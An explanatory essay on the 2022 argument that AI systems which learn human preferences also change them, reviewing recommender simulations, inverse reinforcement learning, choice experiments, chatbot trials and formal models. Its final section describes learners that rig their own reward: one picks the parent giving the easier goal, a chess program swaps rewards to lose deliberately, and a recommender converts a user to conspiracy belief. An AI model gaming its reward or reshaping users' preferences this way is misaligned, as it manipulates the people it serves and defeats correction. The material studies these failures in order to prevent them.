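# AI-driven preference change as an alignment problem: the argument of Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong

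## What the 2022 paper argues and how machines learn preferences

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want. Nobody can write down in advance everything that people want, so many researchers try to build systems that infer it, mostly from what people do and sometimes from what they say they want. Companies do much the same when they build software that picks the next video, song or product for a user. Both groups usually assume that a person's preferences already exist and only need to be measured.

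Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong challenged that assumption in a short 2022 paper, *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Franklin and Ashton were at University College London. In other work that year, Gorman listed her affiliations as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the company Aligned AI, and Armstrong listed his as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They claim that AI systems that learn people's preferences also change them, and that trying to align AI with human preferences is "futile" without acknowledging this.

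The paper went to the workshop on AI for Behavior Change, held on 28 February 2022 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The organisers, in AAAI's *AI for Behavior Change* (2022), asked for research on using AI to encourage people to take their medication, get vaccinated or save for retirement, so the paper brought a warning about side effects to an audience that worked on changing behaviour. It is conceptual, with no new data or formal model. It defines preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. It also sketches how preferences change and proposes a new field of study called Preference Science.

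Four years after the 2022 paper, Kanwal and Tran judge in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that much of the alignment literature still treats preferences as stable targets that exist independently of the system. This is only an informed impression, because they advocate an alternative and did not count papers.

### How a machine learns what someone prefers

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. If a shopper takes an apple and leaves a pear, for example, the observer infers that the shopper prefers the apple. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe the drawbacks of each. People are not fully rational, so their choices can misrepresent what they want, and they can choose only among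 the options in front of them. When asked directly, people may report their preferences inaccurately, and the wording of the question can influence the answer.

That last weakness is serious. Kanwal and Tran cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's classic experiments, in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about the chance of surviving rather than the chance of dying, although the odds were identical. Answers also change depending on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An engineer who distrusts clicks and sends out a questionnaire instead therefore still lacks a neutral way to measure preferences.

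Most people meet preference learning through recommender systems, which choose items to show a user, usually based on records of past behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, recount how Netflix began with the ratings customers gave to DVDs, which are stated preferences, and moved to measures of engagement and then retention because these served its business better. Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what users want. Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment in which researchers compared clicks with people's ratings and found what they called "negative engagement", where users clicked because they could not find what they were looking for. Software that maximised clicks would have shown these users more of the same unhelpful items.

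An AI system maximises its reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The choice of rule matters as much as the quality of the evidence, and Gorman and Armstrong built a small simulation that separates the two. Each day a recommender picks one video out of 1,000 and scores 1 if the user watches to the end and 0 otherwise. Every video has five features that bear on the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that work on the user's irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. A simulated user is more likely to finish a video that matches on both counts, but gets value only from the match with preferences. A recommender with complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average value to the user of about −2.4. A recommender that always picked the video the user would most enjoy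 got them to finish only 46%, with an average value of about +3. These figures depend on parameters that Gorman and Armstrong chose, including the worth of the user's time, so they show that a system can model a person well and still serve them badly, but not how often this happens. The simulated users' preferences never change, so the harm comes entirely from rewarding the recommender for finished videos instead of value to the user.

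In the simulation, a human wrote the reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes a person acting and works out which reward function would explain the actions. To do that, it needs an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. A common one is that people are rational apart from some random noise, and choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Under this assumption, if a listener plays one song over another 73 times out of 100, the first song is worth about one unit more to her. At 88 times out of 100, the gap is about two units. The program collects many such choices and looks for the reward function that makes the whole record most probable.

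The computer scientist Stuart Russell turned this way of thinking into a general proposal for safe AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the proposal's three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell regards the uncertainty as crucial because it keeps the machine tied to the people it serves. The scheme is attractive because nobody has to state human values correctly beforehand. It also treats behaviour solely as evidence of preferences.

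### The argument in four steps

Franklin and the other three authors hold that behaviour has a second job, because it helps to form the preferences that it is meant to be evidence for. One can set out their argument like this:

1. A system learns a person's preferences from what the person does.
2. It adjusts what it shows or offers accordingly, and this changes what the person does.
3. Changed behaviour leads to changed preferences.
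4. So the target moves, and it moves partly because of the system that is aiming at it.

The first two steps should be uncontroversial, since they describe what a recommender is for. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, a companion paper presented at a different AAAI workshop, on AI safety, Ashton and Franklin (2022) sum up the state of opinion in a slide that reads "Behaviour change accepted; preference change unacknowledged". Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong call preference change an externality of behaviour change, using the economists' term for a side effect that those who cause it do not take into account.

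The argument then depends on step 3 and on how strongly one reads it. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (Franklin and Ashton, 2022) applies the same reasoning to social robots and concludes that any change in behaviour a robot induces results in new preferences. That is surely too strong, since a driver who takes a detour because of roadworks does not usually come to prefer it. But the argument requires only that behaviour shapes preferences fairly often, especially where a system acts on the same person day after day.

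Changing preferences do not by themselves make it "futile" to try to satisfy them. An optician expects a patient's eyesight to change and retests it every year or two. But the optician's lenses are not supposed to alter the eyes to fit last year's prescription, whereas a system that both learns and shapes preferences can raise its score either by fitting the person better or by changing the person to fit it. An instruction to maximise the realisation of human preferences does not specify which of these to prefer. Calling that instruction "futile" is therefore defensible, but the word is too strong for every attempt to learn what somebody wants. A program that books one train ticket and never deals with the passenger again has little chance to change the passenger's preferences.

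The paper's conclusion also contains a stronger charge, that the owners of AI systems are altering users' preferences for their own purposes. The four steps do not establish this, because they describe a side effect that can occur whether or not anyone intends it or profits from it.

### One listener, two explanations

Suppose a streaming service suggests songs to a listener. In January she clicks on 50% of the suggestions, and by June she clicks on 80%. The engineers conclude that their model of her has improved.

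They may be right. Suppose half the January suggestions were folk and half were electronic music, and she has always clicked on 80% of folk songs and 20% of electronic ones. Her overall click rate in January is then 50%. When the software detects the difference and drops the electronic music, the rate climbs to 80%, even though nothing about her has changed.

But suppose instead that in January she clicked on half the songs of each kind. After she happened to click on several folk songs in a row, the software began to suggest little else. Months of listening made her fond of folk, and by June she was clicking on 80% of the suggestions. The click rate again rose from 50% to 80%, but this time because the service had changed her taste.

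Splitting the January clicks by genre would help distinguish the two histories, so it would be worth checking. But songs within a genre differ too, so a rise from 50% to 80% on folk alone might still mean that the software had learned which folk songs she likes. Splitting the record more finely leaves the same ambiguity within each smaller group.

The companion paper, *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems*, is about this difficulty. Ashton and Franklin write in the abstract that when a system learns repeatedly from the same people, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned something about its users, whether the users have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. In their slides, they say more bluntly that it is "impossible" to know whether a system is doing a really good job or has altered its users in order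 to do so.

"Difficult" seems the better word, because the service could answer the question by running an experiment. In June it could again offer the listener a random half-and-half mix like January's. If her tastes had not changed, she would click on about 50% of it again; if she had come to like folk more and electronic music the same as before, she would click on about 65%. To learn whether its suggestions caused the change, rather than something else such as a new friend, the service would also need to compare her with similar listeners who had not received them. The records a service ordinarily collects do not contain this information. Kanwal and Tran open with the case of a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan after a weekend of YouTube recommendations. The story is plausible, but they cite no measurement for it, and a viewing history alone would not show whether the recommendations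 created the interest or matched one that already existed.

### A different problem: reading a person who never changes

Even if the listener's tastes were fixed, her behaviour would not reveal them, for a reason that Armstrong, one of the 2022 paper's four authors, had already helped to prove. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could work out from complete knowledge of somebody's behaviour. They write π for the person's policy, meaning what the person does in every situation, and *R* for the reward function, meaning what the person wants. A planner *p*, which contains all the person's rationality, bias and weakness of will, turns wants into actions, so *p*(*R*) = π. The observer sees only π and has to recover both *p* and *R*.

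A machine cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour without further assumptions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can output the same behaviour no matter what the person wants. For example, if a listener always picks folk music, three different accounts would each predict every click correctly: she is perfectly rational and wants folk, she wants nothing and picks folk automatically, or she detests folk and is so irrational that she always makes the worst available choice.

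Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation, does not rule out the last two accounts, silly as they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner together with a reward function. On that measure, all three accounts of the listener are among the simplest possible, because each can be built from the behaviour itself with a few extra instructions. Worse, reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function in the true account leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly any longer, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

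A sensible account, by contrast, is probably long. People who have just been reminded of the last digits of their social security number will pay more or less for goods depending on those digits. A full description of a human planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a sensible account must be long, and they label this claim a conjecture. The theorem that any reward function can fit any behaviour does not depend on it.

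More observation does not help either, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the behaviour perfectly. The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Observation cannot supply these. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. People share many assumptions of this kind, so they read one another fairly well. The result therefore does not rule out machines that learn preferences, provided that somebody builds in the right assumptions.

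Solving Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would not solve the problem of preference change. With flawless normative assumptions, the streaming service would correctly infer the listener's preferences in January and again in June. If her tastes changed in between, it would have two accurate but conflicting descriptions of what she likes, and nothing to determine which it should serve or whether its own suggestions explain the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also arises without preference change, because the behaviour of someone whose tastes never change is just as open to the three readings above.

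In practice, the two problems make each other worse. When clicks rise from 50% to 80%, the listener may have come to like folk more, which is a change in *R*, or she may have become worse at resisting the next suggestion, which is a change in *p*. Unless the service can tell her preferences from her lapses, it can't determine whether it has changed her preferences or how to undo any harm.

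## How behaviour, ability and surroundings change what people prefer

An economist would describe the streaming listener's preference as a ranking, with folk above electronic music. Franklin and colleagues use the word more widely, for any conscious or automatic mental process that brings about liking or disliking. They distinguish conative states, which are directed at bringing something about in the world (wanting rain), from cognitive states, which describe the world (expecting rain). They class desires, habits, emotional reactions, intentions and goals as conative, so all of these count as preferences.

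Franklin and his colleagues define preference broadly because each discipline covers only part of the subject. Economists study choices between options. Psychologists distinguish a preference, which compares things, from a desire, which has a single object, and have found that people judge the same thing differently on its own than beside an alternative. Much of what motivates people is also automatic. Someone who gets into the habit of opening a video app at breakfast may still rank it below reading the newspaper, so an engineer who recorded only that person's rankings would miss the change.

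This definition is so broad that a shopper who craves crisps at five o'clock and doesn't want them after dinner has undergone a preference change. Franklin and colleagues set no minimum strength or duration. If passing moods count, the claim that AI changes preferences is true but trivial, because the weather changes them too. The obvious fix is to keep the broad definition but also test whether changes persist, by asking people again some weeks later.

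A less obvious problem is that the lists of motives Franklin et al. take from behavioural science include beliefs about what an action will lead to. A diner who hears that a restaurant has had a rat problem stops wanting to eat there, but what she wants from a restaurant hasn't changed. Several of the experiments below depend on this difference between changing what people believe and changing what they want.

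### Nine arrows between four boxes

The paper's causal diagram adapts COM-B, a 2011 model of behaviour change, to explain preference rather than behaviour. In COM-B, a person does something when she has the capability, opportunity and motivation to do it. Franklin and colleagues keep capability, which covers physical and mental skills, including attention and willpower. They replace motivation with preference and fold opportunity into choice architecture, meaning the physical, social or digital surroundings in which a person chooses.

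Choice architecture affects preference, because what is in front of people influences what they like. Capability also affects preference, since people on average prefer activities they find easy. Preference and behaviour affect each other, because people do what they like and often do something before they come to like it. Behaviour and capability also affect each other, because practice builds skill and people avoid what they find hard. Behaviour and choice architecture do too, as surroundings influence what people do and people change their surroundings. Choice architecture also affects capability, because people learn better in some environments than in others.

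For example, a viewer finishes a cookery clip on a video app, and autoplay starts a video of a chess game. She lets it run because stopping it takes effort (surroundings to behaviour). After a few weeks she recognises the common openings (behaviour to capability), which makes the games more enjoyable (capability to preference) and easier to follow, so she can sit through longer ones (capability to behaviour). Watching chess may also make her fond of it in its own right (behaviour to preference), so she begins to search for it (preference to behaviour). The app logs the searches and fills her home page with chess (behaviour to surroundings). Some of the new videos are lessons that teach her more about the game (surroundings to capability), and a tempting thumbnail makes her want to watch a game when she had opened the app for a recipe (surroundings to preference).

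That uses all nine of the diagram's arrows. Four boxes allow twelve, and the missing three would run from preference to capability, from preference to choice architecture and from capability to choice architecture. The diagram therefore implies that a person's likes and skills can alter her surroundings only through what she does. It rules out little else. It gives no effect sizes, and if the viewer watched twice as much chess in June as in January, any of several routes could explain it. The same arrows would fit if she got bored and watched half as much. Franklin and colleagues describe the diagram as preliminary, and it works better as a checklist of what to measure than as a testable theory. The recommender has no box of its own and is grouped with the rest of her surroundings under choice architecture.

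### Does doing lead to liking?

Most of the alignment argument depends on the causal link from behaviour to preference. To support this link, Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong cite *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, in which Ariely and Norton (2008) argue that people often construct preferences on the spot, influenced by passing circumstances, and then mistake the result for a stable taste. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, quote Ariely and Norton's term for what follows, "self-herding": people look back at what they did, infer that they must have liked it, and act accordingly. For example, if an irrelevant number influenced what somebody once paid for wine, that price can guide what she pays later.

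Jack Brehm introduced the classic free-choice experiment in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. For half a century, psychologists took this "spreading" as proof that choosing an item changes how much people like it.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that spreading can appear when nobody's liking has changed, because ratings are noisy. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6.6 for one album and 7.4 for another, and she happens to rate both at 7. Asked to choose, she will probably take the second, because she likes it better. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 6.6 and 7.4. The chosen album has gained 0.4 and the rejected one has lost 0.4, a spread of 0.8, though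 her liking for both albums is unchanged. As with the listener on the streaming service, a choice carries information about a taste as well as possibly altering it. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated such experiments 10,000 times with fixed preferences and reproduced the pattern psychologists had reported.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is wrong as stated, although a restricted version survives. The error has limited consequences, because neither the simulation nor the experiments that researchers designed in response to Chen and Risen depend on the proof. In one design, a control group rates everything twice and chooses only afterwards. Any spreading in that group must be an artefact, so researchers can subtract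 it. In another, Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations after telling them that the names would flash up for two thousandths of a second. The screen showed only meaningless strings of letters, so the choice could not reveal an existing preference. People still came to like the destination they thought they had picked. When a computer made the choice, their liking did not change.

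Choices do change preferences, but less than textbooks claimed. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier pooling of conventional studies. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A later meta-analysis devoted to the question, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, also found that the effect is real.

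If liking rises only when people believe they chose, as Sharot's computer condition suggests, the video app's autoplay should change taste less by this route than a page of thumbnails from which the viewer picks. Autoplay could still change her taste through familiarity or by teaching her the game.

A mistaken belief about what they chose can lead people to argue against their own stated views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. A trick clipboard then swapped two of the statements for their opposites but left the ratings in place. For example, someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now read that she had agreed it should be permitted. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at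 least one reversed statement as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said. People noticed more often when they held strong views, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals where they had marked 1 or 9.

Hall and colleagues revealed the trick at the end of the session, so they could not test whether the new views would have lasted. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* reports shifts in political views that were still present about a week later, most clearly among people who had been free to defend at length answers they had never given. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, also found lasting change in two experiments, the first with 140 people. But these experimenters deceived people about their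 own earlier answers, which a recommender does not ordinarily do.

### Experiments with AI as the listener

The best recent evidence about AI concerns whom people prefer to talk to when something upsets them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 1,951 participants in total. The first was a survey. In the other two, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to five minutes of text chat with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human was a stranger with the same instructions to be supportive.

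Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap held whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

Most of this gap opened because people who talked to a human stranger became more willing to do so again. Among them, the share wanting an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%, and they reported that the stranger had been much less judgemental than they had feared. Among participants who talked to an AI, about 68% had wanted one beforehand, and the conversation barely changed that share. The comparison is rough because the before and after questions differ slightly in wording, and the software gave an AI partner to anyone it could not match with a human within three minutes. Still, it suggests that five minutes with either partner can shift a choice, and that here the human shifted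 it more.

The fourth study lasted longer. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or free conversation. At the start and end, they asked people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and people could name both an AI and a human.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
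|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free conversation | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Adjusted for starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and a little over twice as high in the free-conversation group. According to the abstract, the shift happened because conversations "turned personal". That explanation is a little too simple, because the free-conversation group moved nearly as far towards AI, although emotional support made up under 10% of its conversations, compared with 43% in the personal group. Only the personal group moved reliably away from humans.

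Everyone in the month-long study used ChatGPT, so the comparison tests the effect of conversation topic, not of using AI. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis, and those who kept up a daily chatbot task for a month may be unusually open to chatbots. The researchers also did not observe whom participants confided in.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied the AI's manner instead of the topic. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The sycophantic one affirmed whatever they thought. People usually preferred friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral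 one (0.19 standard deviations). People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and felt no less understood by them.

### A changed belief or a changed want?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give an example that helps sort these results. Someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might mislead her about the facts, so that she takes the forest for scrubland. It might lead her to care less about forests. Or it might draft a letter for her that fails to express what she still thinks. Only the second changes what she values, yet she could sign the same petition in all three cases. Sharma and colleagues looked for the risk of each in 1.5 million conversations with the assistant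 Claude. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They could seldom see what users did or thought afterwards, so these rates don't show how often users actually changed.

Under this classification, much of what Shi and colleagues found in the short experiments may be a change of belief. After five minutes with the AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. A man who has always wanted a patient listener and discovers that a chatbot is one has learned something about chatbots, but his wish for a patient listener has not changed. His preference has still changed under the paper's broad definition, because he now likes an option that he used to avoid. The distinction matters for a system that tries to satisfy him, because new information about chatbots could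 reverse a change of belief but might not reverse a new want.

Political opinions are even harder to classify, because a person's attitude to a policy combines beliefs about its effects with views about what matters. The field experiments on recommender feeds measured such opinions.

### Recommender feeds

The paper's main example is the recommender system, on which field experiments have produced conflicting results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

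*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others. Switching it on for people who had used the chronological feed moved their views on several issues in a conservative direction, but did not change their party allegiance. Switching it off had no comparable effect on opinion, much as in the Facebook trial. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. In the diagram's terms, their behaviour had altered the choice architecture, and the alteration outlasted the algorithm. This may also explain why the Facebook trial found no effect on opinion, since it removed the algorithm from people who had already used it for years. Neither experiment measured whether users had come to want different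 things from their feeds, which is the change that the 2022 paper is about.

### How much of Preference Science exists

Franklin and colleagues asked for controlled experiments that vary capability, behaviour and surroundings, with preference as the main outcome. They also wanted simulations built on valid assumptions about how preferences change, and research conducted under ethical and legal rules inside the companies that hold the data.

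Company research has come furthest. OpenAI worked with outside academics on the 28-day study, and the researchers registered their plans in advance and had an ethics board's approval. Franklin co-authored a Google DeepMind trial that passed an internal ethics review. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to earlier sessions for one group, a profile drawn from a questionnaire for another, and no information about the user for the third. Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, at about the same rate in all three groups. Tailoring also did not make them more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice.

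That null result is some evidence against the 2022 argument, in which a system changes people by learning their preferences and adapting to them. Repeated contact seems to have caused most of the change, and tailoring very little. A defender of the argument could reply that five days is short, and that nobody had set the chatbot to maximise anything in that time, whereas a commercial recommender maximises clicks or viewing time.

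The experiments mostly vary the surroundings, by changing the chatbot or the feed, and record what people say they want. None of these AI trials set out to vary capability, for example by teaching one group to spot flattery before the conversations began. In August 2026, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, were still calling for basic measures of how users change and records of conversations over long periods. They warn that people who know researchers are reading their chats may not behave as they would alone, which applies to every chatbot trial described here. Those trials also last measured preferences as the conversations ended. A survey after a month without the chatbot would show whether the participants had acquired a new preference or only something closer to the shopper's craving for crisps.

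## Why learning a preference can reward changing it

The 2022 paper describes a feedback loop between what a system learns and what people like, but it does not explain why the system would push people in one direction rather than another. Other researchers have built models that explain this, and their findings depend on whether people's preferences drift on their own, change as a side effect of the system's work, or change because the system scores better when they do.

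### Drift and side effects

People's preferences change even when no AI is influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many years of life they stood to gain and how much they drank. The analysis covers 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each session. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same case about 6% to 20% of the time, and they did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

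The researchers also trained a small neural network on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with unstable answers and unstable decision rules than for people who were stable on both counts. Inattention alone could produce that gap, because random answers are unpredictable. A better sign of real change is that predictions for the unstable group got worse as more comparisons separated them from the training data. This happened for three of the four sessions used for training. Constant noise would make predictions bad but not steadily worse. Growing boredom might make them steadily worse, though, and Keswani and colleagues could not distinguish considered changes of mind from the effects of fatigue.

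No AI tried to influence these participants. When preferences only drift, a system has the same problem as the optician, but somebody must also decide which changes it should follow.

Side effects are harder to fix by measuring again. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin (the first author of the 2022 paper) and Osindero model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant holds a model *M* of its user's values *V*. At every step, *M* moves a fraction λ of the way towards *V*, while *V* moves a fraction α of the way towards *M*, because the user relies on an assistant that treats her as if her values were *M*.

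If a user's appetite for risk has risen from 0 to 1 while her assistant's model of it is still at 0, then with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, she is back at 0.8 after one step and the assistant's model has reached 0.1. If nothing else acted on her, the two would eventually meet at one third, so she would lose two thirds of the increase. The full model also includes friends, circumstances and chance, which can pull her elsewhere, but it doesn't reward the assistant for holding her back. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an assistant with a fixed pull can keep people attached to values that no longer suit their circumstances, though they assume the pull and do not measure it.

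### The child who chooses which parent to ask

A learner has a reason to influence a goal it is still learning when its score depends on that goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent gives a definite answer, which becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal, so it gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives a reward of 1. Whether the child is really learning depends on what the parents would say.

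Suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on which career. Asking either of them then reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*: the goal depends only on the world, and the learner's actions merely provide evidence about which world it is in. If *h* is everything the learner has done and observed, *w* is a possible world and *R* is a goal, then

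P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *w*) P(*w* | *h*), summed over all the worlds *w*.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so it can't make either answer more likely by choosing which parent to ask. The process is *unriggable*, meaning that the expected goal, E[*R* | π], is the same for every policy π. But it is still influenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the world makes one of them the right goal, and the child's choice of parent determines which one it learns.

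A chess example shows how an unriggable learning process can still reward a program for changing what it learns. A coin toss decides whether the program plays white and gets a reward if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a 50% chance of being selected, so the process is unriggable. The program makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

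Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now *riggable*, meaning that E[*R* | π] ≠ E[*R* | π′] for some pair of policies. The child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1. It would ask her even if doing so reduced its reward by one point under either goal, because 9 is still more than 1. It would then be giving up a point by the standard of both goals to end up with the easier one.

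Armstrong and colleagues also trained programs on a small board, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracted 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary program avoided them. Its goal then stayed half banker and half doctor, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by that mixed goal. It scored −0.1 by the doctor's goal.

Their remedy is counterfactual, and they compare it to instructions about an envelope. If a machine is told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in the envelope during the next hour, it can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that somebody *would have* written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering, because what it writes is no evidence of what that person would have written. On the board, the counterfactual program's goal was whatever the mother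 would have said if asked, and it went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

The remedy requires designers to specify a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to correct the machine later.

The parents in this example never change their minds. The child manipulates what it learns by choosing which parent's answer to hear, and a streaming service could do something similar by never testing whether a listener likes electronic music. Talking the mother into favouring banking would be different, because it would change her preference.

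Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that most remedies for tampering with a reward function fail when a system can alter its users. Several, including the counterfactual one, assume that people's true preferences do not affect what the system observes next. A recommender cannot meet that condition because it learns from clicks, which depend on preferences. It could instead build a model of the user's tastes and be rewarded for recommending what the model predicts she would like. But if she then became interested in politics on her own, the recommender would keep catering to her old tastes.

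### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model changes in the person mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They cite the 2022 paper for the point that fixed preferences are unrealistic. Stuart Russell, who proposed the three principles for safe AI, is a co-author.

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers anything in a person's head that affects how she evaluates events, including beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The transition rule becomes *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so an action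 *a* can change the person's cognitive state from θ to θ′ as well as the state of the world from *s* to *s*′. Two reward functions may score the same event differently, and nothing in the model determines which should count.

In their main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step a recommender can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores the content at −100 and inaction at +10. Bob the believer scores the content at +100 and inaction at −100.

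Suppose the recommender is scored by Bob's preferences at each moment. Showing him conspiracy content at all *H* steps scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2), while doing nothing scores 10*H*. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, by 20 to 0. Over three steps, showing him the content scores higher, by 100 to 30, and over ten steps by 800 to 100.

Giving Bob's first objection more weight would only delay the point at which influence scores higher overall, as long as the weight is finite. If he scored the first exposure at −1,000, influence would still score higher from the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states where the person can't return to the first. Over a long enough period, influence scores higher if the person's average score after the change is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best average without it.

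Concluding from the arithmetic that Bob is better off as a believer requires the scores of the two Bobs to be on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish this, and point out that each Bob would have a motive to exaggerate. They also give an example with the same numbers, in which a fitness app nudges a tired woman off the couch and she is soon glad of it. Many people would welcome that influence but object to the influence on Bob, so the numbers alone are not enough to judge whether a change is acceptable.

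### Changing who keeps the score

Recommenders that maximise clicks come closest to scoring by current preferences, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. A recommender could instead score by the person's initial preferences, and it would then have no reason to change the original Bob. But if Bob was already a believer when it learned his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because a believer will ask for more of the same.

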